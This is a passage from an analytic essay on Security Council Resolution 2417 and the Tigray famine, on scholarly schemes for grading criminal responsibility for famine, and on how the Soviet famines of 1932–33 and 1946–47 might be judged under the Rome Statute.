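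The Council discussed Tigray in private in November and December. African members wanted the African Union to mediate first, and the Council made no public statement. *The Ethio-Eritrean Hunger Plan for Tigray and the Failure of Resolution 2417* (de Waal, 2021) reports that by the following spring, unpublished surveys in six places had found acute malnutrition in 24% to 34% of young children, against a famine threshold of 30%. In April Mark Lowcock, the head of OCHA, gave the Council an alarming briefing, and its members issued what de Waal calls a "pallid" press statement.

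OCHA did not send its white note until May 2021, six months into the war, when much of Tigray was already in the emergency phase. In June, the IPC estimated that about 350,000 people were at the catastrophe level.

The note did not lead to a prompt public meeting either. Lowcock said in Devex's *Russia, China foiled UN meetings on Tigray famine, says Lowcock* that he had sent it partly to get the Council to meet openly, and that Russia and China helped Ethiopia delay this "for months and months and months". Both countries regarded the war as Ethiopia's internal affair. African members also objected to a formal meeting on the note, according to *Conflict and Food Insecurity* (2025), a briefing by the research organization Security Council Report. De Waal thinks the African members' reluctance allowed Russia and China to threaten a veto.

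The Council later held open briefings on Ethiopia but never agreed on measures against those blocking food. Lowcock also accused Ethiopia of pressing UN agencies not to proceed with a famine declaration. The agencies needed Ethiopia's permission to work there. Ethiopia's ambassador to the UN denied Lowcock's claims and called the accusation of deliberate starvation "completely out of this world".

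The war ended in November 2022. Researchers at Ghent University suggested that as many as 600,000 civilians may have died, 60% of them (about 360,000) from starvation. Lowcock believes that the delay in New York cost lives. He may be right, but public pressure might not have opened the roads. Goetz finds that US and EU measures did little to change how the war was fought.

### Resolutions 2573 and 2761

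In April 2021, while people in Tigray were starving, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2573. It condemns attacks that deprive civilians of objects indispensable to their survival and urges warring parties to keep food systems and markets working. Most of this was already in Resolution 2417, but the new resolution gave more prominence to the destruction of infrastructure, which can leave people without food or water even when aid convoys can get through.

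Resolution 2761, of December 2024, deals with hunger that the Council's own sanctions can cause. An aid agency may have to pay a port fee to a company controlled by a group under UN sanctions. The payment could violate an asset freeze, so the agency or its bank may decide not to make it. Goetz notes that counter-terrorism rules held back aid before the Somali famine of 2011. In 2022, Resolution 2664 exempted humanitarian aid from UN asset freezes, but for the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda the exemption was due to expire after two years. Resolution 2761 made that exemption permanent.

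### Warnings, sanctions and hunger since 2018

Goetz lists white notes on these places up to 2024:

- 2018: South Sudan and Yemen, separately;
- 2020: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, north-east Nigeria, South Sudan and Yemen;
- 2021: Tigray;
- 2022: northern Ethiopia, north-east Nigeria, South Sudan and Yemen;
- 2023: Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Haiti;
- 2024: Sudan and Gaza.

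That is seven or eight notes in about six and a half years, depending on whether Sudan and Gaza count as one. The 2022 note came more than a year after the note on Tigray and covered places where 648,000 people were at catastrophe level. In 2023, African members opposed a formal meeting because Burkina Faso was not on the Council's agenda, so members held an informal dialogue instead.

Sanctions on this ground are harder to count, because the Council usually lists people for several reasons at once. Goetz gives as examples Malong and two people whom the Yemen sanctions committee listed in 2021 for making the humanitarian crisis worse. But Security Council Report's *Conflict and Food Insecurity* (2026) describes accountability for starvation as an underused tool, particularly in Gaza and Sudan.

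Meanwhile, hunger has grown. Action Against Hunger's *What can we do?*, an aid organization's guide to the resolution, reports that 282 million people faced acute hunger in 2023, nearly triple the 2016 figure. The number rose to about 295 million in 2024 and fell to 266 million in 2025. But the 2025 count covered 47 countries, down from 53, so the actual number of hungry people may not have fallen. IPS's *Consequences of Inaction* (2026) calls 2025 the highest year on record, but the 2024 figure was higher.

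The increase is clearer for hunger driven by conflict, from 74 million people in the preamble of Resolution 2417 to 147 million in the Secretary-General's report for 2025.

### The debate of August 2026

On 25 August 2026, Denmark chaired a Council debate on hunger and conflict in which more than 80 representatives spoke. The Danish foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, called the resolution a powerful tool whose potential "remains untapped". The Secretary-General, António Guterres, reminded members that they had said they were willing to consider sanctions.

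Many speakers wanted the Council to act before a famine begins. The Nordic countries asked it to consider sanctions and to set "clear timeframes for action", according to the United Nations transcript *Food under fire* (2026). A deadline would change the procedure more than most of the other proposals, because members can currently receive a white note and let months pass without acting. The Maldives wanted the warnings to identify the countries most exposed and give practical options for prevention.

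The World Food Programme made five requests in the *WFP Acting Executive Director's briefing to the UN Security Council* (Skau, 2026): keep food, farm supplies and aid moving across borders; use Resolution 2417 much earlier; protect civilians and food systems; protect aid workers; and provide more money. The Red Cross made a similar case for prevention in *Early action and respect for IHL can prevent acute food insecurity* (ICRC, 2026), where IHL means international humanitarian law, the law of war.

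The main legal disagreement was over hunger far from the fighting. The war with Iran had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, raising the price of fuel and fertilizer, and WFP estimated that up to 45 million more people could go hungry if oil prices stayed high. In its concept note, *Food Under Fire* (UN Security Council, 2026), Denmark asked how the resolution's early warnings could cover such effects. Russia replied that the resolution needed neither "an expanded interpretation" nor new mechanisms.

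The text partly supports each side. In the preamble, the Council recognises that conflict can cause hunger indirectly, by disrupting markets and raising prices. But in paragraph 12 it asks for reports on hunger "in armed conflict contexts". That wording fits Sudan, where food prices have risen during a civil war, much better than Sri Lanka, where the Hormuz crisis has also pushed people into hunger but there is no war.

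### Has the resolution failed?

De Waal concluded in 2021 that Tigray was the test of Resolution 2417 and that the UN had failed it. He wrote that the resolution provided "only the draft for the apology that might one day be forthcoming". Action Against Hunger likewise finds that the resolution has not significantly influenced how wars are fought. The famines in Gaza and Sudan support that judgment.

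The rise in global hunger is weaker evidence against the resolution, since the Council's procedures do not determine how many wars begin or how much donors give. Somalia avoided famine in 2017 and 2022, which Skau cites as evidence that early action works. These cases give the resolution less support than they first appear to, because the first came before the resolution existed and Skau credits the second largely to donors, especially the United States. Somalia's government also wanted the aid, whereas Ethiopia's government was blocking it in Tigray, so a warning there could help only if other states were willing to put pressure on Ethiopia.

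Defenders of the resolution point to changes in what governments and investigators monitor and say. Salvatore Zappalà, a legal scholar, considered the unanimous vote a greater success than the resolution's contents (Zappalà (2019), in *Conflict Related Hunger, ‘Starvation Crimes’ and UN Security Council Resolution 2417 (2018)*). Reporting has since improved. Security Council Report's *Conflict and Food Security* (2022) complained that the Secretary-General's annual report on protecting civilians still tended to give the resolution a page or less, but the Secretary-General's 2023 report had a long section on hunger. UN experts on Yemen cited the resolution in their legal analysis, and in 2020 the UN commission on South Sudan produced the first report by such a body devoted entirely to starvation as a method of warfare. Some of this might have happened without the resolution, but it gave investigators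 and diplomats a text that every Council member had accepted.

This is a real change, but it has not extended to the Council's decisions. Many reformers want more regular white notes and a permanent UN official responsible for the issue. These would help in cases like Tigray, where the note came late. They would have helped less in Sudan, because Council members already had the warning. They met about hunger there in March 2024, five months before the IPC confirmed famine in Zamzam camp, but did not prevent it.

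Goetz's suggestion that OCHA publish a version of each white note could be more useful and would not depend on the Council agreeing to act. A public warning would also help prosecutors, because an official who kept a road closed after reading it would find it harder to deny knowing that people would starve.

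## How scholars grade responsibility for famine

Resolution 2417 applies only to armed conflict, but governments have also caused famines in peacetime, through anything from deliberate killing to incompetence. Since the 1980s, scholars have tried to work out which kinds of conduct deserve punishment. They start from the economic finding that people can starve in a country that has enough food for everyone.

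### From food supply to decisions

The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people. In *Poverty and famines*, the Indian economist Amartya Sen (1981) argued that people starve when their household's "entitlement" (the food it can get with what it owns and can earn) collapses. This can happen whether or not the total supply of food has fallen, whereas most accounts of the Bengal famine had blamed a shortage of rice.

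Suppose a fisherman's daily catch buys four kilos of rice. If the price of rice quadruples and the price of fish stays the same, his catch buys one kilo. If soldiers impound his boat, he has no catch to sell. Either way, his family may starve while the rice merchants still have plenty.

In *The Purposes of Starvation*, Conley and de Waal (2019) recount that the British in wartime Bengal impounded the fishing fleet for fear that a Japanese invasion force would use it. Wartime economic policy helped make rice too expensive for many people, and the War Cabinet refused to divert grain ships sailing from Australia to Britain. Historians still argue about how short of rice Bengal was, but whatever the size of the harvest, officials can be blamed for choosing to impound the boats and not to divert the ships.

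Weather does not reliably predict where famine occurs. In *Famine Crimes in International Law*, the American lawyer David Marcus (2003) points out that Sudan has better growing conditions than Botswana, yet Sudan has had repeated famines while Botswana has avoided them despite chronic drought. Sen's explanation is that rulers who face elections and a free press have strong reasons to prevent famine, and he observed that no functioning multiparty democracy had ever had one.

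Sen's theory concentrates on legal ways of getting food, so it is less useful for explaining looting, as he acknowledged. It also explains how people lose their food but does not address who benefits. The Indian political scientist Amrita Rangasami focused on the beneficiaries. She described famine as a process in which "starvation is imposed and accelerated", and thought its length depended on what the beneficiary wanted.

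Alex de Waal, who quotes Rangasami, treats famine as something people do to other people. In *Towards a Social Theory of Genocidal Starvation* (2025), he points out that the verb "to starve" can take an object. He had already argued in the 1990s that famines result partly from abuses such as seizing farmers' land, stopping herders from moving and silencing protest. He has since added that deaths are an incomplete measure of the harm. Hungry families sell their land, turn relatives away and scatter, so a community can cease to exist even if most of its members live. People in Sudan named the famine of 1913 *Julu*, meaning "wandering".

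De Waal wants this social destruction to inform the law of genocide. Evidence of it could help prove a perpetrator's intent, but genocide through conditions of life still requires a plan to destroy the group physically. His account also leaves open how much blame officials deserve when they starve people without meaning to, the question Marcus addressed.

### Marcus's four grades

Marcus coined the word "faminogenic" for conduct that creates or helps create a famine. He sorted governments' faminogenic conduct into four degrees and argued that only the two worst are criminal.

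| Degree | State of mind | What the government does | Criminal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Intent or knowledge | Uses hunger as a tool against a population | Yes |
| Second | Recklessness | Keeps a policy after learning that it is causing mass starvation | Yes |
| Third | Indifference | Ignores a food crisis that it could arguably relieve | No |
| Fourth | Incompetence or corruption | Cannot respond effectively to a drought or price shock | No |

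A person commits a first-degree famine crime by "knowingly creating, inflicting, or prolonging conditions" that cause or contribute to the starvation of a significant number of people. A person commits a second-degree famine crime by "recklessly ignoring evidence" that policies he or she is responsible for creating, inflicting or prolonging are causing a significant number of people to starve.

"Prolonging" covers an official who did not start a famine but kept it going, and "contribute" means his conduct need not be the only cause. Neither definition specifies a number of victims or expressly requires a death.

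Marcus is less clear about the mental state for the first degree. His definition requires knowledge, but he also describes the offender as someone "determined to exterminate a population through famine", which implies purpose. The trade minister in the earlier dam example, who knew that workers would die but did not want them to, fits the definition but not the description. The definition better reflects what Marcus meant, because he later assigns first-degree guilt to a grain collector who merely knows that a family will starve.

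Marcus leaves out indifference and incompetence because officials in those cases often lack the state of mind that criminal law requires. A minister whose relief system breaks down in a drought may be doing his best. An example of indifference is Emperor Haile Selassie's government, which, according to Marcus's history of Ethiopia, largely ignored the hunger that followed a series of droughts in the early 1970s.

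This explanation fits incompetence better than indifference, since an indifferent minister may know that people are starving. He differs from a reckless minister mainly in that his own policies did not cause the hunger. This distinction is hard to maintain when a government has grain and refuses to release it, because the refusal could count as prolonging the famine.

Marcus could have avoided this difficulty by making it a crime to violate the right to food, but he rejected that approach. The main treaty on economic rights commits states to realizing the right "progressively", as their resources allow. He thought it unfair to imprison an official for failing to meet a duty that sets no immediate standard of conduct.

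Existing law offered less support for a recklessness standard than for a knowledge standard. Marcus read the cases as requiring at least knowledge for direct responsibility, although trial judges at the Rwanda tribunal had accepted a lower standard for extermination in 1999. He therefore relied on superior responsibility, a doctrine under which superiors can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they consciously disregard information about those crimes and do nothing.

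In his example, an official sets a grain quota that is lawful on its face. A collector takes a family's last food, knowing that they will starve, and so commits a first-degree crime. The official reads reports of the starvation but keeps the quota in place. He then shares responsibility for the collector's act, and his own crime is second-degree.

Under Marcus's scheme, an economic programme that ends in famine creates criminal liability only once the people enforcing it realize that they are starving others and this information reaches the officials in charge.

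### Two grades in one famine

Marcus applied his scheme to the Ethiopian famine of 1983–85, which killed about 400,000 people in the north. Kenya had the same drought but no famine. For years, Ethiopia's military government, the Dergue, had taxed farmers heavily, imposed large grain quotas and forced them to sell to the state at very low prices, so in a bad year farmers had neither stored grain nor the money to buy any.

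By 1982 the Dergue's own relief commission was reporting severe shortages, and by 1983 foreign journalists were reporting mass starvation. In 1984 Ethiopia's leader, Mengistu Haile Mariam, nevertheless chaired a meeting that planned ten more years of collectivization. Dawit Wolde Giorgis, then head of the relief commission, recalled warning Mengistu of a terrible famine and being told not to let "petty human problems" consume him. Marcus classes the economic policy as a second-degree crime because the Dergue, though it may not have wanted a famine, continued the policy after seeing the evidence.

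In Tigray and Wollo, where the army was fighting rebels, he finds first-degree crimes. Aircraft bombed markets, and farmers worked at night to avoid the raids. Officials refused travel permits, so hungry people could not go where there was food or work. Relief went mainly to places the army held, where soldiers conscripted young men who came for grain and detained others for resettlement. Many villagers chose to go hungry rather than go there for relief. The foreign minister told an American diplomat that food was "a major element in our strategy against the secessionists".

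The case for the first degree is strong, because agricultural policy does not easily explain bombing a market and blocking the roads to it. The evidence of Mengistu's attitude to the economic programme depends more on Giorgis, who broke with the regime and had his own part in it to explain. The commission's reports do support his account of the warnings.

It is less certain which grade fits most of the deaths. De Waal considers the military campaign the principal cause, while the researchers Jason Clay and Bonnie Holcomb give more weight to collectivization and the drive for central control. Both views fit Marcus's scheme. A court that treated the two crimes differently would have to decide how many deaths to attribute to each.

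### Nine purposes of starvation

Marcus graded officials by what they knew. Bridget Conley and de Waal of the World Peace Foundation instead identified nine purposes for which perpetrators use starvation. In the last four listed below, death is usually a by-product.

| Purpose | One of their cases | Part played by hunger or death |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a group | German forces drove the Herero into the desert in 1904 | Death is the aim |
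| Controlling a population | Portuguese resettlement camps in colonial Mozambique | Hunger weakens resistance, though many camp deaths come from neglect |
| Gaining territory | The siege of eastern Ghouta in Syria, 2013–18 | Hunger forces surrender |
| Flushing people out | Guatemalan troops destroyed crops in the mountains, 1982–83 | Hunger drives people into areas the army controls |
| Punishment | The siege of Sarajevo, 1992–95 | Suffering puts pressure on the other side's leaders |
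| Extraction or theft | Militias in Darfur paid themselves by looting, 2003–05 | Death is a by-product |
| Extreme exploitation | German prisoners of war in Soviet labour camps | Death is a by-product |
| Provisioning a war | Bengal, 1943 | Death is a by-product |
| Remaking society | Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | Death is a by-product |

One way to tell whether starvation is a method or a by-product is to ask whether the plan would still work if the victims found food elsewhere. A siege would fail, so starvation is its method. Starvation is a by-product when a militia steals a village's cattle, because the militia keeps the cattle whether or not the villagers eat.

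Some of Conley and de Waal's cases are harder to classify. In southern Sudan in the mid-1990s, rebel factions used severely malnourished children to attract food drops, then took most of the food at gunpoint after the aid workers left. In eastern Ghouta, a businessman with government connections controlled a crossing into the besieged area and profited from what passed through it. Both schemes depended on hunger or scarcity but did not require anyone to die.

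This matters for a charge of extermination, because a by-product is by definition not a purpose, and lawyers still dispute whether knowledge is enough.

Conley and de Waal think officials usually learn that their policies are causing famine, because it takes months or years to reduce a population to that state. They write that "No modern famine has unfolded in silence." Even Mao's officials, under the strictest censorship, knew about the calamity. The argument is persuasive for leaders who continue a policy into its second year of mass death, but weaker for the first months or for a junior official who sees the figures for only one district.

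The two also propose the term "starvation crimes" for the existing offences, from pillage to forced displacement, that can together produce mass starvation. They do not offer it as a new legal category. They follow Marcus in saying that international criminal law already prohibits recklessly causing famine, but that claim is too broad for the ICC, where recklessness is generally not enough for liability.

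### Smaller harms and slower ones

Rhoda Howard-Hassmann's *State Food Crimes* covers crimes by states that deny food to their citizens or to others for whom they are directly responsible, including cases where hunger is widespread but does not amount to famine. In four cases followed up to April 2015, she found starvation in North Korea, massive malnutrition in Zimbabwe, widespread malnutrition in the West Bank and Gaza, and food shortages in Venezuela that had not yet caused massive malnutrition. In the chapter *North Korea* (2016), she uses Marcus's scale and judges the famine there to be reckless at best and possibly intentional.

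She also suggests adding "neglect" to Marcus's four categories, to cover hunger in rich democracies. In *Liberal Democracies and the Right to Food* (2016), another chapter of the book, she reports that 5.9% of American households had to reduce what they ate in 2013. In Canada the figure was 2.5% in 2011–12.

Howard-Hassmann uses "crime" in a moral as well as a legal sense and concedes that some of what she describes is lawful. Her broader definition is useful for comparing governments and for identifying harm long before many people die. Prosecutors need a narrower definition, because they cannot use a term that covers both a meagre welfare payment and a blockade to identify who should stand trial.

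Randle DeFalco argues in *Invisible Atrocities* (2022) that even the gravest slow harms attract little attention from prosecutors because lawyers and the public recognize an atrocity by its appearance. He calls this expectation of horrific spectacle the "atrocity aesthetic". Unlike a massacre, which happens in one place on one day, a famine kills people at home over many months, often through measles or cholera.

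South Sudan shows how many slow deaths can go unnoticed. Between 2014 and 2018, only two counties reached the famine phase of the IPC scale, for a few months, and several thousand people died there. Conley and de Waal estimate that there were 380,000 deaths above the normal rate across the country, about half of them from hunger and related causes.

In its Sarajevo prosecutions, the Yugoslavia tribunal concentrated on sniping and shelling, and Conley and de Waal complain that it missed the use of deprivation as collective punishment. This focus fits DeFalco's theory, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. The tribunal had no separate starvation crime to charge, and studies of the city found malnutrition but no crisis-level deprivation, so prosecutors with limited time had good reasons to choose the shelling, whatever they thought an atrocity looked like. DeFalco's theory is more convincing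 for Cambodia, where hunger and related causes accounted for an estimated 69% of 1.75 million deaths.

### From grades to convictions

Anyone who uses these ideas in court has to deal with the rule that there is no crime without law. Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to construe the definitions of crimes strictly, not extend them by analogy, and resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. Marcus anticipated this objection, arguing that the elements of the crimes he described already existed, scattered through international law.

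His reply works for the first degree, at least where that degree overlaps with extermination or the war crime of starvation, but it is much weaker for the second. By his account, a superior is guilty of reckless famine only if a subordinate has knowingly caused one, yet his definition does not mention subordinates. If no clerk sees enough of a policy to know that people will starve, superior responsibility would not cover a minister who ignored the full picture, though the definition might.

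Every crime against humanity requires an attack on civilians. This is another problem for Marcus, who admits that a plan to annihilate people can hardly be reckless. He responds by citing rulings from the Yugoslavia tribunal that did not require a separate plan if the acts were widespread. The ICC cannot follow those rulings because the Rome Statute requires a state or organizational policy.

Marcus also argues by analogy that it makes no sense to punish mass starvation in war but not in peace. This is a strong reason to create a new crime, as he wanted and later treaty drafts have attempted, but Article 22 bars courts from using it to convict someone under an existing one.

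Even if the crime were well drafted, prosecutors would still have to trace the causes of a famine. Conley and de Waal note that a defendant can instead blame poor health care, climate, an economic crisis, or the unintended effects of war. Marcus cites estimates that floods did no more than 15% of the damage needed to cause North Korea's famine. Such a figure may show that policy mattered more than weather, but it cannot show which deaths a particular minister caused. Marcus's word "contribute" makes causation easier to prove, though he does not specify how large the contribution must be.

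Dannenbaum, who favours a crime specific to famine, adds that aid workers hold much of the evidence and may lose access to hungry people if they help a prosecutor. He also doubts that trials are always the right response. In 2018 he described the ICC as under pressure from withdrawals and powerful states, and American sanctions have since increased that pressure. He warned that people who work in international criminal justice tend to resist peace deals and amnesties. That resistance could do harm in a wartime famine, because a ceasefire may let food reach people years before a court reaches a verdict.

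Marcus was more hopeful. He thought that the threat of prosecution would encourage governments to admit aid, and that a clearly defined crime would bring greater consequences for governments that avoided naming it. In 1985, for example, the Reagan administration reported that Ethiopian policies had caused starvation but declined to call this a deliberate policy. His model was the Genocide Convention. Yet, as he recounts, American officials in 1994 avoided the word "genocide" for fear of having to act in Rwanda, so a clear legal label can also give governments a reason not to acknowledge the crime.

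Conley and de Waal argue that criminal liability may not deter anyone but can change what people regard as acceptable. Howard-Hassmann wants a new treaty with punishments, but she expects more from rights inside a country than from foreign courts. Besides the vote and a free press, she stresses the rights to own property, to work and to move, which let people feed themselves before a famine begins.

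## Famines caused by economic programmes

Several of the worst famines of the twentieth century resulted from plans to make a country richer or to win a war. Officials took food from farmers and herders, then gave it to workers they considered more useful or sold it abroad to buy machines. Some of these officials fit David Marcus's second grade, recklessness, but a prosecutor at the ICC would have to prove at least that they knew people would starve. For the Soviet famine of 1932–33, there is unusually full evidence about whether officials knew this.

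### Grain for machinery

In 1928 the Soviet leadership decided to industrialize quickly and make agriculture pay for it. The state needed grain to feed a growing number of factory workers and to sell abroad. It shut down the private grain trade and made peasants deliver grain at fixed prices. From the winter of 1929–30 it forced them into collective farms and took their land, horses and most of their livestock. *Food Shortages, Hunger, and Famines in the USSR, 1928-33* (Werth, 2016) describes the countryside as becoming a "domestic colony" for industry.

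Planners set quotas that were supposed to leave rural people enough to eat. When the harvest fell in 1931, the government did not lower what it took, and hungry peasants ate their seed, which reduced the next crop. The official harvest figures for these years are inflated, so Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, worked out more realistic ones from secret planning documents. Their figures for Ukraine, in millions of tons, show how the state's share grew:

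| Harvest | Grain produced | Grain taken by the state | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% |

In 1932, Stalin reduced Ukraine's original grain quota and the state took less grain than the year before, though the harvest shrank faster than deliveries did. Luciano writes that the government raised the quota by 44% once it knew the harvest would be poor, which gives the wrong impression of that year.

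After the 1932 deliveries, rural Ukrainians had about half a kilo of grain per person per day, less than the 0.778 kilos they needed under Soviet guidelines. If the state had taken grain only to feed Ukraine's own towns, everyone in the republic could have had 0.79 kilos. Losses in storage and transport, perhaps 5%, would have brought that slightly below the guideline, but the guideline allowed for heavy labour and was well above what people need to survive. Markevich and colleagues also find that the other Soviet republics grew enough to feed themselves without Ukrainian grain.

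The Soviet state collected grain by force. A decree of 7 August 1932 made taking even small amounts from a collective farm punishable by death or ten years in a camp. Ellman (2007), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited*, counts more than 200,000 sentences under the decree in 1932–33, apparently including over 11,000 death sentences. Brigades searched houses for hidden grain and, where a village had missed its quota, took other food as a fine. Officials blacklisted such villages and cut off their trade. In January 1933, Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to peasants trying to leave.

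### Exports and warnings

Soviet grain exports paid for industrial equipment and continued through the famine, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Soviet Grain Exports* notes. The government exported much less than it had planned, but Ellman calculates that the grain it sold abroad in 1932–33 could have fed more than five million people for a year.

Ukraine's national museum of the famine argues that stopping grain exports would not have harmed industrialization, because world wheat prices had collapsed and timber and oil earned more (Holodomor Museum's *Export of grain*). Ellman accepts that the industrial programme needed grain exports. Low prices could support either view, because a government short of foreign currency has to sell more grain when each ton earns less. Whether industrialization needed the exports affects how people judge the policy, but it would not supply a defence in court, because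 the Rome Statute does not excuse extermination on the ground that it funded something useful.

Stalin received many warnings. In February 1932 Hryhorii Petrovsky, Ukraine's head of state, proposed seeking help from abroad. In June he wrote to Stalin that he had seen swollen and starving villagers, who asked him why the government had created "this artificial famine". In April 1933 the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov described to Stalin what officials were doing to peasants in his district. Stalin answered that these peasants were waging a "silent" war against Soviet power.

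Relief was small and came with conditions. Markevich and colleagues calculate that Ukraine received about 15 grams of aid per person per day in 1932. In spring 1933 the authorities gave starving collective farmers 100 to 400 grams of flour for each day worked, so that they could sow the next crop. Anyone who missed the work target got nothing. Werth cites reports that officials in some places inspected people each morning to decide who was fit enough to be worth feeding.

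About seven million people died across the Soviet Union, though estimates run from 5 million to 10.8 million. Between 2.6 and 3.9 million of them died in Ukraine.

### A ranking of consumers

The Russian historian Elena Osokina calls the Soviet rationing system a "hierarchy of consumption". A person's ration depended on their city, job and workplace, and on whether they worked at all. Steelworkers got more than textile workers, and workers got more than their own children. Moscow and Leningrad ranked highest among cities.

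As food ran short, officials removed people from the bottom of the ration list. In Odesa, according to Werth, 470,000 people were entitled to ration cards in September 1932 but only 360,000 the following March. In Berdychiv, a town of craftsmen and small workshops with some 60,000 people, the police recorded 800 deaths in April 1933 alone.

Pianciola (2018), in *Ukraine and Kazakhstan*, traces the scale of the famine in Kazakhstan to a decision of July 1930. Peasants all over the Soviet Union had been slaughtering their animals instead of giving them to the collective farms, and meat was disappearing from the big cities. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, ordered extraordinary requisitions of livestock. The plan for the next year was to take up to a third of the Kazakhs' herds. Most Kazakhs were herders who depended on their animals for food.

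The meat went mainly to Moscow, Leningrad and the industrial centres of Russia, and the live animals went to collective farms elsewhere. News of the famine was reaching Moscow by 1931, but the requisitions continued until 1932. By then only 10% to 15% of the livestock remained. About a third of all Kazakhs died in the famine.

Other historians have blamed the government's campaign to settle the nomads. Pianciola (2022), in *Sacrificing the Qazaqs*, replies that the state collectivized and settled other nomadic peoples too, and none of them suffered on a comparable scale. The neighbouring Kyrgyz republic also had many herders, but the government left it out of the mass requisitions because of how planners had divided the country into economic regions, according to Pianciola (2017), in *Stalinist spatial hierarchies*. The contrast between the two republics makes it much more likely that the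 requisitions, rather than communist policy towards nomads in general, turned hunger into mass death.

Pianciola concludes that the leadership "consciously sacrificed" the Kazakhs. Werth calls their famine the "direct but unplanned" result of destroying the herding economy. The two are compatible if "unplanned" means only that nobody set out to kill Kazakhs. Stalin's government wanted the meat and would have taken it whether or not the herders had anything else to eat. At least from 1931, then, the Politburo acted with knowledge but without purpose, like the trade minister in the dam example.

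### What Stalin intended

No one has found a document in which Stalin ordered a famine. According to Pianciola, no serious scholar still thinks Moscow organized one to exterminate the Ukrainians. Historians disagree instead about what Stalin was doing from the autumn of 1932, when the famine had already begun.

R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, who wrote the standard economic history of the famine, think that bad weather and misguided policy caused it and that Stalin did not want the deaths. They cite his cuts to grain quotas and exports, and the relief he approved. Ellman replies that these cuts may only show that there was no more grain to take. In his view, Stalin wanted to kill the peasants he considered "counter-revolutionaries" or "idlers", but needed the rest as soldiers and workers.

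Ellman's evidence includes a plan from early 1933 to deport two million people. The secret police estimated the cost at 1.4 billion roubles, and the leadership soon cut the number of deportees drastically. Ellman suggests that starvation was a cheaper way of getting rid of the same people. The timing is consistent with this, but he cites no document comparing the two methods, so it remains speculation. The closed borders and Stalin's letter to Sholokhov are better evidence of what Stalin was willing to do.

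The other disagreement is about the meaning of intent. For Davies and Wheatcroft, a leader who exports grain to import machinery does not intentionally starve peasants, even if he is certain that some will starve. Ellman answers that the legal meaning is broader, citing a 1985 decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. That decision let a jury infer intent if death was a natural consequence of the act and the defendant foresaw it as one. British judges have since tightened the test to virtual certainty, which is also how ICC judges read Article 30. The tighter test would make it harder to prove that Stalin intended starvation in 1931, but would make little difference for the spring of 1933.

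Historians disagree about whether Stalin singled out Ukrainians. The American historian Terry Martin showed that by the summer of 1932 Stalin saw peasant resistance in Ukraine as a nationalist threat. Martin concluded that the famine was not a deliberate genocide of Ukrainians but that nationality did play a role, and Pianciola considers this the most balanced view. Others, including Andrea Graziosi and Norman Naimark, think the famine meets the UN definition of genocide.

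New data support the claim that Soviet policy was biased against Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues compared death rates in nineteen provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Among provinces with similar growing conditions and equally large towns, those with more ethnic Ukrainians had more famine deaths. A wholly Ukrainian province would have lost 51 more people per 1,000 than one with no Ukrainians. The state also took more grain from provinces with more Ukrainians than from equally productive provinces with fewer, which explains about half of the difference in deaths.

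Nineteen provinces is a small sample, but the pattern also appears among districts within provinces and among Ukrainians living outside Ukraine. Weather does not easily explain it. But the pattern does not establish why officials took more from Ukrainians. They may have wanted to destroy Ukrainians as a group, or to break the resistance of the farmers they trusted least, a motive that fits persecution better than genocide.

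### The famine of 1946–47

The Soviet government responded to the drought of 1946 much as it had to the famine of 1933. The drought ruined crops in Ukraine, Moldova and parts of Russia, which had not recovered from the German invasion. The government increased grain exports and kept enforcing its procurement targets in the countryside. In September it issued a decree "on economising in the consumption of grain", which took many people off the ration lists.

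Between one and two million people died in the Soviet famine of 1946–47, most of them in the first half of 1947. Luciano reports that Moldova lost about 5% of its population. The Soviet Union refused to join the International Emergency Food Council, which organized relief after the war, because members had to share their economic statistics.

Historians disagree about this famine too. The Russian historian Venjamin Zima calls it a premeditated punishment that restored the party's control over the countryside after the war. Nicholas Ganson sees the deaths as collateral damage from dogmatic policies. In an earlier article, Ellman found that the state had enough grain to prevent the famine or at least make it much smaller. People with a right to state rations, such as urban employees, usually survived, while the others had, in Sen's terms, lost their entitlement to food.

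Stalin could not claim ignorance of the consequences in 1946, because he had seen the same policy result in famine in 1933.

### Luciano's verdicts

Luciano asks how the ICC would judge the two famines if they happened today in a member state. He takes for granted that the court would have jurisdiction and reaches these conclusions:

| Crime | 1932–33 | 1946–47 |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide | No | No |
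| Persecution | Arguable in his analysis, rejected in his conclusion | No |
| Extermination | Yes | Yes |
| Other inhumane acts | Yes | Yes |

He does not classify the 1932–33 famine as genocide because he thinks the leadership attacked landowners and farmers for their place in Soviet society, not for their nationality. The victims of the 1946–47 famine were peasants of many nationalities, including Russians, so he classifies it as neither genocide nor persecution.

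Luciano contradicts himself on persecution in 1932–33. In his analysis, he finds that the leadership "consciously discriminated" against Ukrainians, but in his conclusion he says that the necessary intent was missing. The analysis is more convincing, particularly given the figures on grain deliveries. It is also consistent with his view on genocide, since a ruler can single out a group for harsher treatment without trying to destroy it.

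More seriously, his finding of extermination in 1946–47 contradicts his own definition of the crime. He says that extermination requires a specific intent to destroy part of a population, but later writes that the leadership "did not mean to cause the consequences" and only knew that they would almost certainly follow. The finding holds only if knowledge is enough, which is the better reading of the Rome Statute but not the one he adopts. The evidence of purpose is stronger for 1932–33, because the state also prevented starving people from looking for food.

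Luciano treats the requirement of an attack on civilians as easily met because the requisitions were national, organized and brutal. He describes the policy behind them as collectivization and industrialization, but a defence lawyer would say that neither was a policy of attacking anyone. The blacklists, searches and closed borders are better evidence of an attack, because they harmed peasants directly and any industrial purpose they served depended on that harm.

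Luciano names Stalin and Lavrentiy Beria as the defendants, and wrongly says that Beria ran the interior ministry during both famines. Beria ran it only from 1938 to January 1946, and in 1932–33 he was a party leader in the Caucasus. A prosecutor might still connect him with the later famine through his seat in the Politburo. For the earlier one, men such as Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, whom Stalin sent to collect the grain, would be much better defendants.

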